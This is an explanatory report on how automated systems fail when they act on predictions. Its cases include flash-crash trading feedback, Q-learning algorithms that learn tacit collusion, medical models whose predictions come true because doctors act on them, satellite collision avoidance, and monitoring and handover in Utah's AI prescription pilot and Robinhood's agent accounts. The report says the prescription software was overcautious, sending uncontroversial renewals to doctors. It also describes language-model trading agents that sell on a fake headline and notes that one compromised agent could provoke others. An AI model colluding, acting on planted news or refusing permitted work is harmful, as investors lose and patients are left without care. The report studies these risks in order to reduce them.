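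A simple model shows how the loop works. Let $V$ be the volume per minute that would occur without the algorithm, and $S_t$ the algorithm's sales in minute $t$. Each contract it sells generates $m$ contracts of trading in total, counting the sale itself. Then

$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(V + m S_t)$$

If sales settle at a constant level, that level is

$$S = \frac{0.09V}{1 - 0.09m}$$

Each extra contract sold in one minute causes $0.09m$ extra sales in the next. If $m$ is below about 11, these extra sales shrink each minute and total sales settle. Above that, sales keep growing until the order is finished or something stops it. The table assumes an outside volume of 20,000 contracts a minute, which is an invented figure.

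| Trading generated per contract sold ($m$) | Settled sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,978 | 38 minutes |
| 5 | 3,273 | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 18,000 (not reached before the order ends) | 10 minutes |
| 12 | None | 8 minutes |

A designer who tested the rule on a calm day, with $m$ close to 1, would have seen a slow, steady sale. The real algorithm sold about 2,700 contracts a minute on average, but we can't work out $m$ from that average alone, and $m$ must have changed as buyers withdrew. The model also leaves out the price. The algorithm had no minimum price, which would have stopped the selling whatever the value of $m$.

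### How much the sell program mattered

In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and sellers were already having trouble finding buyers when the program started.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the record of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the other days. These traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Kyle argues that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to cause the crash or prevent it. They slowed the fall by buying in the first minutes, then made it worse by selling what they had bought.

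Nanex, a market data company, disputes the program's role more directly. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, it argues that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately at the best available price. If so, the program waited for buyers rather than pushing the price down. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the program's own trades, found that about half its orders did trade immediately. Another group found that trading showed signs of abnormality hours before the crash.

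In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders. Spoofing works because other traders and their programs respond to the false orders. How much his orders contributed to the crash is also disputed.

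These accounts make it doubtful that the program alone caused the crash. But the feedback could still have occurred, because a program that ties its trading rate to volume trades faster when volume rises, whatever caused the rise. The program probably made an already fragile market worse, though we can't know how the afternoon would have gone without it.

### Learning to trade less aggressively

The feedback in 2010 hurt the seller along with everyone else. But trading programs can also respond to one another in ways that benefit all the firms running them at other investors' expense.

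Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If each maximises its own profit, each buys 4 units. The price rises by $8, leaving a profit of $4 per unit, so each makes $16. If each bought only 3 units, the price would rise by $6 and each would make $18. But either could then cheat by buying 4.5 units, which would earn it $20.25 and leave the other with $13.50.

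Cartel members usually rely on an agreement to prevent such cheating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning algorithms would refrain from cheating without an agreement. In each period of their simulation, two algorithms learn the value of a new asset and choose how much to trade. A "noise trader" places random orders. A market maker sets the price from the total of these orders, without knowing who placed which. Another group of investors responds to the price but not to news about the asset's value.

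The algorithms use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated long-run value, $Q(s,x)$, for every order size $x$ in every situation $s$. After a trade that earns profit $\pi$ and leads to situation $s'$, the algorithm updates one entry:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right]$$

The weight on new experience, $\alpha$, is 0.01, and the weight on the future, $\rho$, is 0.95. A situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 price levels, 10 asset values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. Each algorithm starts by choosing orders at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates. Neither algorithm can observe the other's orders or send it messages.

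Dou and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale from 0, the competitive profit, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. In a market with little random trading and many investors who ignore news, the average over 1,000 simulations was about 0.75, which put profits about 10 percent above the competitive level. The increase is small because even a perfect cartel could add little to profits. In the $12 example, it earns only 12.5 percent more than the competitive profit.

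### Two ways to reach the same restraint

In that market, the algorithms used the last price to detect aggressive trading. If the price had responded only moderately to the asset's value, both traded cautiously. If it had responded strongly, both traded aggressively for about two periods, which cost them both money. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. To test this explanation, the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, and the extra profit disappeared.

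Early in training, both algorithms learn to trade aggressively because large orders do well against an opponent that acts at random. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that cautious trading earns more after a moderate price response. Cautious trading produces another moderate response, so the pattern sustains itself. After a strong response, aggressive trading remains the best choice, and it acts as a punishment even though neither algorithm planned it.

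Price triggers fail when random orders dominate the price, because the algorithms can no longer infer each other's behaviour from it. A bias in how they learn still leads them to trade cautiously. If a large order coincides with bad luck and loses heavily, the algorithm lowers its estimate of what such orders earn and stops placing them, so it may never correct the estimate. Good luck has only a temporary effect, because the algorithm keeps placing large orders until ordinary results bring the estimate back down.

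The researchers confirmed the difference by forcing one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a single period. With little noise, both algorithms traded aggressively in the next period, but with a lot of noise, the first algorithm gained at the expense of the second, which did not react. Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Under both, stronger collusion made the market less liquid and left prices further from the assets' real values.

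### Doubts about real markets

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second around the clock, that is between about eight months and almost 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them. Training this way would remove the delay, but each firm would be training against its own imitation of its rivals, so the algorithms might not coordinate once they traded with each other in a real market.

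The main experiments also used two traders with the same kind of algorithm, and collusion weakened as the researchers added more traders. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that the wider literature on algorithmic collusion also mostly covers two firms with identical algorithms. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes the threat to real markets as still debated and the evidence as mixed.

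*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found higher margins in two-station markets where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. This finding may not apply to trading, because petrol stations display their prices on signs, while a trader sees a market price that mixes everyone's orders. The paper also proposes adding a penalty to an algorithm's learning rule so that threats of punishment cannot sustain collusion. The penalty seems less likely to work against the learning bias, which involves no threat, and a firm would need a reason to adopt a rule that might lower its profits.

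Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. He objects more to the label than to the result, since other investors get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called. The label matters in law, though, because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent. Dou and colleagues therefore expect existing law to leave this behaviour largely untouched.

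### Many agents that react alike

Language-model agents can all make the same trade at once, even if they learn nothing while trading, because many of them use the same few models and read the same news. Suppose 400 agents each have a 5 percent chance of selling on a given morning. If they decide independently, about 20 will sell, and 50 or more are extremely unlikely to. If they all react identically to the same headline, all 400 will sell on one morning in 20, on average, and none will sell on the others. A developer who tested one agent alone would see the same 5 percent chance in both cases.

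Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If $n$ forecasters are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation $c$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

independent ones, so 1.4 out of ten corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68. In another study they cite, simulated traders who read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and more capable models behaved more alike.

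Wang and Saxena gave three current language models a shareholding and a fake headline, and all three sold everything. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that decide in the same way. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in a single order and the orders arrived almost together. In a separate test without fake news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

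How far this applies to a real market depends on how much of the trading such agents do. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, but that count doesn't show how much money the accounts control or how similar their instructions are. Shared software can also make agents behave alike, as the nine-symbol list did in the cryptocurrency fleets described earlier.

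The main experiments cover many agents that receive the same false information. An attacker could instead take over one agent and use its trades to provoke the others. Wang and Saxena compare five earlier studies that attacked trading agents directly, and none examined whether harm spread from a compromised agent to other agents or the market. Such studies usually measure what happens to the agent under attack, but a large loss in one account could leave the market unaffected, and a small, well-timed sale might trigger trades by many other agents.

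### Medical predictions that come true because doctors act on them

The pneumonia models did not account for the treatment past patients had received. A prediction about a patient can also change that patient's treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) work out when this harms patients without making the model look less accurate.

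In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The side effects are severe, so the hospital decides to limit the treatment to patients with the best chance of surviving six months. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and the patients who lost the treatment were the ones who had benefited from it.

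Suppose there are 500 patients in each group. With radiotherapy, 60 percent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 percent of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, survival stays at 60 percent for slow-growing tumours but drops to 20 percent for fast-growing ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy (invented numbers) | Deaths, slow-growing | Deaths, fast-growing | Total deaths | AUC |
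|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 300 | 500 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 200 | 400 | 600 | 0.71 |

For a model that sorts patients into two groups, AUC is the average of two proportions, which here are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing tumours. At first both are 300 out of 500, so AUC is 0.60. After the change they are 300 out of 400 and 400 out of 600, so AUC rises to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 100 more patients had died within six months.

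The proof of this result assumes a simple setting:

- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- The model divides patients into two groups, and doctors now treat only one of them.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

The new policy does harm if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefits from it, or gives treatment to a group that the treatment hurts. AUC rises if the change in policy widens the gap between the groups' outcomes and falls if it narrows the gap, so a rise can accompany either harm or benefit.

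| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | What a rise in AUC means |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at highest risk | No one | Harm |
| Patients at highest risk | Everyone | Benefit |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Benefit |
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm |

AUC can fall because a model is helping patients. Suppose a model picks out 500 patients with a 30 percent risk of a heart attack from 500 others with a 10 percent risk. Neither group was being treated, but doctors now give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 75 heart attacks, but AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital might withdraw the model because it became less accurate, even though its accuracy fell because the treatment worked.

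van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could shed new light on results such as the poor performance of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan. That would require the alerts to have changed patients' treatment enough to prevent cases, and the low AUC alone can't show whether they did.

Another common test is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 percent of the patients it gives a 40 percent chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40 percent for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 percent survived after the change. A calibration check would have found this discrepancy. It would also have flagged the heart attack model, which predicted a 30 percent risk for patients whose risk was now 15 percent. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction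 only if it made no difference to outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because treatment changed only for patients on whom the change had no effect.

Real doctors seldom treat everyone or no one, and real models use many more than two groups, so the proof doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. The researchers' simulations suggest that it doesn't require extreme conditions, since harmful policies with a rising AUC appeared even when the treatment was beneficial on average. In some cases AUC rose by more than 0.1. Some doctors already use predictions this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment expected to be futile. If the treatment would have helped some of them, their deaths without it will still make the score look accurate.

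### Two satellites that can both move

An operator avoiding a collision in orbit also has to predict what the other satellite's operator will decide. Operators forecast satellites' paths several days ahead, using their own data and tracking from sources such as the US Space Force. They calculate the probability that two satellites will collide. If that probability passes a threshold, commonly 1 in 10,000, an operator fires a thruster some hours beforehand so that the satellites pass further apart. SpaceX has automated this for Starlink, its network of internet satellites. The company sends forecasts to the satellites, whose onboard software plans and carries out the manoeuvres.

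A forecast that assumes the other satellite will stay on its path can fail if that satellite also has avoidance software. Suppose satellite A will pass 50 metres above satellite B, and each avoids collisions by climbing 300 metres. If only A climbs, they pass 350 metres apart. If only B climbs, they pass 250 metres apart. But if both climb or both wait, the gap is still 50 metres. Choosing at random doesn't solve this. If each satellite climbs with probability $p$, the chance that both do the same thing is

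$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is never less than one half. The operators need a rule that gives the manoeuvre to one of them.

When two satellites might collide, their operators' different thresholds for manoeuvring sometimes happen to determine which one moves. SpaceX has told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses its satellites, that Starlink uses much lower risk thresholds than the usual 1 in 10,000, including 1 in a million. If the collision risk is 1 in 100,000, a Starlink satellite with the 1 in a million threshold moves and another operator's satellite with the usual threshold does not, but if the risk is 1 in 1,000, both may move.

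In September 2019, ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus was due to pass close to a SpaceX Starlink satellite, and the danger was that both operators would wait instead of moving. When they first exchanged emails, the collision risk was about 1 in 50,000 and neither planned to move its satellite. The risk later rose above 1 in 1,000, but SpaceX said that a fault in its paging system kept its staff from seeing the later messages. ESA raised Aeolus's orbit, and the satellites passed safely.

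The opposite concern arose in 2021, when OneWeb, a rival internet operator, asked SpaceX to switch off a Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could move its own satellite without the other one reacting. SpaceX told the FCC that the risk had never reached the threshold for a manoeuvre and that the two companies had coordinated normally. Whatever the risk was, they had to turn off the Starlink satellite's automation to make its behaviour predictable.

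Coordination is harder if an operator doesn't publish its plans. SpaceX reported that in late 2025, another company's satellite was forecast to pass about 9 kilometres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice and cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX detected the change and moved its own satellite. The original forecast was sound as long as the other satellite stayed on its path.

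Starlink satellites made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2024 and May 2025, or almost 800 a day, up from roughly 50,000 in the previous six months, according to SpaceX's report to the FCC. The count depends on the collision-risk threshold for manoeuvring as well as on traffic, so it is not a count of near misses. But each manoeuvre makes other operators' forecasts of that satellite's position out of date until they receive its new path.

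No treaty sets right-of-way rules for satellites like those that exist for ships. Some operators have made their own arrangements. Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way, and NASA's spacecraft stay on course unless SpaceX tells the agency otherwise. The FCC's 2020 debris rules require licence applicants to certify that they will assess collision warnings and reduce the risk if necessary. The rules list steps such as contacting the other operator and sharing data about the satellite's path, but leave the operators to decide which satellite should move.

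## Limits, fallbacks and handover to people

An omission in a specification does harm only if nothing stops the resulting action in time. Operators have three main ways to stop an action while the system is running. A hard limit blocks actions beyond a fixed boundary, a fallback takes over when the system can't continue normally, and a handover transfers a decision from the system to a person. Designers have to specify these defences too, and those specifications can also be incomplete.

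### What each defence needs

A hard limit is more reliable when a runtime monitor enforces it than when it is part of the system's own instructions. A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches the system in operation and can block or stop it. The market access rule requires brokers to have controls of this kind. A monitor also needs information that doesn't come from the system it checks, which DART's collision avoidance lacked.

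A monitor limits only the quantity it measures. Suppose a separate chip in an insulin pump blocks any dose that would take the past hour's total above 10 units. If a faulty controller gives 4 units every hour overnight, the wearer receives 32 units in eight hours and the chip never blocks a dose. A second limit of 12 units in eight hours would catch this, but it would also block the second dose for a wearer who needs 9 units for a large dinner and 5 more for a late snack.

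A fallback needs a trigger, a set of actions and a way back to normal operation. For a handover, designers have to decide who takes over, what that person can see, how long they have, and what the system does if nobody answers. For example, a pump that prompts its wearer to confirm a dose at 3 a.m. needs a rule for what to do if the wearer stays asleep.

### Whether there is a harmless way to stop

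How readily a system should stop depends on what stopping costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is about to do harm, $C$ the harm if it does, and $S$ the harm from stopping it when nothing was wrong. If stopping always prevents $C$, it is worthwhile when

$$pC > (1-p)S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{S}{S+C}$$

If stopping unnecessarily does a thousandth of the harm of continuing when wrong, the system should stop once the probability that it is wrong exceeds about 0.1 percent. If the two harms are equal, it should stop only when it is more likely than not to be wrong. The ratio of these harms differs greatly between finance, healthcare and space. The times in the table are rough.

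| System | What happens if it stops | Time a person usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft in cruise | It waits and misses some observations | Days or weeks |
| Lander in descent | It crashes | Seconds on the Moon, none on Mars |
| Trading program | It keeps positions that can still lose money | Seconds to minutes |
| Insulin pump | Glucose rises, and ketones can build up within hours | Minutes if glucose is falling fast, hours if it is rising |
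| Prescription renewal | The patient may run out of medicine | Days, if the patient asks early enough |

The formula doesn't apply to the lander, because stopping causes the crash instead of preventing it. The lander needs a fallback that keeps it flying, such as a second way to estimate its height.

Stopping a trading program can leave a firm worse off than letting it run. Suppose a program buys $5 million of shares and is set to sell index futures a second later to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If a monitor stops the program between the two orders, the firm holds the shares without the protection. Knight Capital had the same problem on a much larger scale, because it still held its unwanted positions after the bad orders stopped.

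Withholding a medicine can injure a patient, just as giving the wrong one can. People who stop taking the blood thinner apixaban too early have a higher risk of stroke, and people with heart disease who suddenly stop taking metoprolol, a blood pressure drug, can have a heart attack. The US labels for both drugs include warnings about these risks.

### How a spacecraft enters safe mode

Safe mode is a spacecraft's standard fallback. Onboard software checks for problems such as a low battery, a computer fault or a loss of orientation. When it finds one, it cancels the commands in progress and turns off the science instruments and other nonessential equipment. It may also switch to a backup computer. The spacecraft then points its solar panels at the Sun, or its antenna at Earth if it doesn't depend on sunlight, and transmits at a low data rate until it receives instructions. Engineers find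 the cause, send corrections and restart the equipment in stages.

NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing old images and storing the commands for the flyby at the same time. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, and the team lost contact for about 80 minutes. A signal and its reply took nine hours, but engineers resumed science operations on 7 July, having missed about 30 observations. For the flyby, they put the spacecraft in a different mode, in which it would respond to a fault by trying to recover and return to its schedule instead of waiting for help, because waiting would have meant missing Pluto.

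Safe mode also depends on conditions that engineers can break by accident. SOHO, a solar observatory run by ESA and NASA, needed one of its gyroscopes to control its roll in emergency mode. To make the gyroscopes last longer, engineers changed a command procedure to turn that one off, but they omitted the command to turn it back on. In June 1998 an error in another setting triggered the emergency mode. Operators noticed that two gyroscopes disagreed and switched off the one that was working. SOHO then fired its thrusters to correct a roll that didn't exist, started to spin, and lost contact with Earth.

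Engineers recovered SOHO over the next three months. The emergency had lasted more than five hours, so the operators had enough time, but they misinterpreted what they saw. The investigation board concluded that checking at any point during the emergency whether the first gyroscope was spinning would have prevented the loss.

### How a market-wide trading halt works

All US exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below its previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and each exchange then holds an auction to set a reopening price for each share. A fall of 13 percent before 3:25 causes a second pause, and a fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the day. The 7 percent limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

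A halt gives people time to check their programs and find buyers, but it doesn't close their positions or repay their loans. Only a fall in the index triggers it. Exchanges have a separate rule that pauses trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015, that rule caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, while the S&P 500 never fell far enough for a market-wide halt. Many of the pauses were in funds that hold baskets of shares. With some shares not trading, dealers couldn't easily work out what a basket was worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

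Traders can also respond to the halt itself. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Once the first pause ended, anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to hurry before the second limit locked them in. On 7 January the market passed both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night.

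### How Utah's software renews a prescription

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic uses all three defences. Its hard limit is a list of permitted drugs, its handover is a referral to a doctor, and its fallback is to refuse the request. The state and the company signed the terms in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a request goes through these steps:

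1. The patient creates a free account, and an outside company verifies their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name. If it can't, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support.
3. The software looks up the patient in Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a doctor.
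4. A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor.

The software can't start a new drug or change a treatment. It must refer any case that falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information, suggests a complication or exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. The agreement doesn't give the thresholds, so an outsider can't tell how many cases the referral rule would cover.

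Human review decreases as the pilot proceeds. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision after the renewal has been sent, and from then on they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. In this last phase, a wrong renewal has at least a 90 percent chance of not being reviewed. The first phase could also miss a rare problem. If one patient in 1,000 had a dangerous condition that the software overlooked, there would be a 78 percent chance that none of the first 250 patients had it.

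### The drug list and what a pharmacy record omits

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful, because the list includes metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid. The memo itself mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, and it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

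The memo, dated 6 May 2026, explains what the software can miss. A pharmacy database records which drugs a patient collected. It doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, pregnancy, or a hospital note that a doctor stopped the drug. The chatbot can ask about these things, but the patient may not know or may forget. The office concedes that such information matters most for long-term illnesses, the conditions the pilot is meant to cover.

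The office still advised against requiring access to a patient's full health record. By one estimate, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people who most need the service. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office preferred that Doctronic ask each patient to share their record or accept a free video or phone appointment, and that it record the reason if they refused both.

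The memo proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the 192-drug list. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor. Patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The proposal doesn't name ticagrelor, which is also on the list and has a bleeding risk similar to clopidogrel's. A rule for the whole class of drugs would have covered it.

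### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment, because patients can develop side effects or start taking other drugs. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of a patient on blood thinners who develops a stomach ulcer. Many of his patients' circumstances have changed when he sees them after six months, he told Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

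The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that a doctor still approved every renewal and that the software screens each one for side effects and interactions. The state can also change or cancel the pilot. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, later told Perrone that Doctronic had so far been too cautious, often sending uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

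Results from the first five months support Boyd's description. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Doctor's view | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
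| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the cases where the software recommended it. That leaves about 22 of the 1,000 requests in which the software recommended renewal but neither doctor found it appropriate. The State of Utah's slides for the board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other.

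These figures don't resolve the board's objection, because a system that makes unnecessary referrals can also approve renewals it shouldn't. The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient didn't mention an ulcer and the database didn't show it, both the software and the doctor could approve a dangerous renewal. To measure such omissions, researchers would have to examine some of the patients or obtain their full records. The American College of Physicians (ACP) likewise argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

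The early safety reports are reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where its software and doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system, and the office did not yet have strong evidence of benefit.

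### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

Fierce Healthcare reports that about seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase and the state had begun an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would reduce unnecessary referrals but could let through more cases that a doctor should see. The article describes the second phase as a check of 10 percent of cases, a much weaker safeguard than the agreement's review of every decision for 1,000 patients.

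The state made some changes after the criticism. Its slides list one removed drug, better rules on health records and clearer liability terms, although Perrone reports that several drugs were removed. Doctronic's terms had excluded its liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

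The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has largely stayed out of this. A spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot but wanted to encourage innovation while putting safety first. Doctronic regards its service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts think the service falls under the FDA's authority.

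The agreement's first 12 months ran to late October 2026, and it could be extended once, by up to a year. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots, along with Legion, Nolla and August AI. Utah had just approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). One approval that month lets Nolla's software write a patient's first prescription for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The new pilots have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), but Doctronic began without one.

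### Robinhood's accounts for trading agents

In finance, Robinhood leaves most of these choices to the customer. Since 27 May 2026, customers have been able to connect an AI agent of their choice to a separate brokerage account. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent can trade only with the money in that account. Customers get a notification whenever it trades and can disconnect it with one tap. Disconnecting the agent stops new trades, but the customer still owns whatever it bought.

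Customers can review an agent's orders in advance or let it trade without confirmation, according to an analysis on LexBlog by lawyers at Husch Blackwell. The agent can trade only in a separate account, but it can read the balances, positions and order history of the customer's other accounts. The separate account therefore limits what the agent can spend, but it doesn't stop the agent from passing information about the other accounts to the company that runs it.

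The hard spending limit is enforced outside the agent and works well for ordinary share purchases, but it leaves gaps. If an agent makes $20,000 in December and loses it in January, the customer can owe tax on the December profit after the money has gone. The limit may also become weaker as Robinhood adds products. The service started with shares only, and The Information reports that options trading followed within weeks and that cryptocurrency is planned. Someone who buys an option can lose only its price, but someone who sells one can sometimes lose far more, so how well the limit protects customers depends on which options trades the agent can make.

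Customers bear the losses. Robinhood says it doesn't supervise or audit the agents, and warns that they can misinterpret instructions and may be hard to stop in real time. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, mostly to experiment, and that some used their agents mainly for research.

*Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) describes a letter that members of Congress sent to SEC chair Paul Atkins on 24 June. They asked what oversight and investor protections applied and whether the SEC had assessed the risks to markets. They also asked what brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves were legally responsible for, and whether Congress needed to pass new laws.

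The legal questions are difficult because existing law assumes that a person makes the decisions. The law against spoofing, for example, depends on the trader's intention. The lawyers on LexBlog point out that it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent places and withdraws orders by its own logic. They also consider it unsettled whether an agent that trades for a customer is giving investment advice and, if so, whether its developer or the platform is the adviser. Robinhood's terms can assign losses to the customer but can't settle these questions.

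### How often people catch a wrong recommendation

Utah's first phase depends on doctors noticing when the software is wrong, and Robinhood's approval setting depends on customers doing the same. Experiments in medicine suggest that even experts often follow wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent for the least experienced and 46 percent for the most experienced.

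In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 percent accurate. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Showing which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on barely helped. If clinicians received biased advice in a fraction $q$ of cases, the average change would be

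$$2.9(1-q) - 11.3q,$$

which is positive as long as $q$ is below about 20 percent. A tool can therefore improve care on average while its reviewers do badly in the very cases where it is wrong.

Advice changed fewer decisions for the worse in Kate Goddard and colleagues' *Automation bias* (2014), a study in which 26 British general practitioners prescribed for 20 written cases before and after seeing a computer's advice, some of which was wrong. The advice turned a wrong prescription into a right one in 13.1 percent of cases and a right one into a wrong one in 5.2 percent. Committing to an answer first may have made the doctors more willing to disagree with the advice. Utah could test this by having some reviewers decide on a renewal before they see the software's recommendation.

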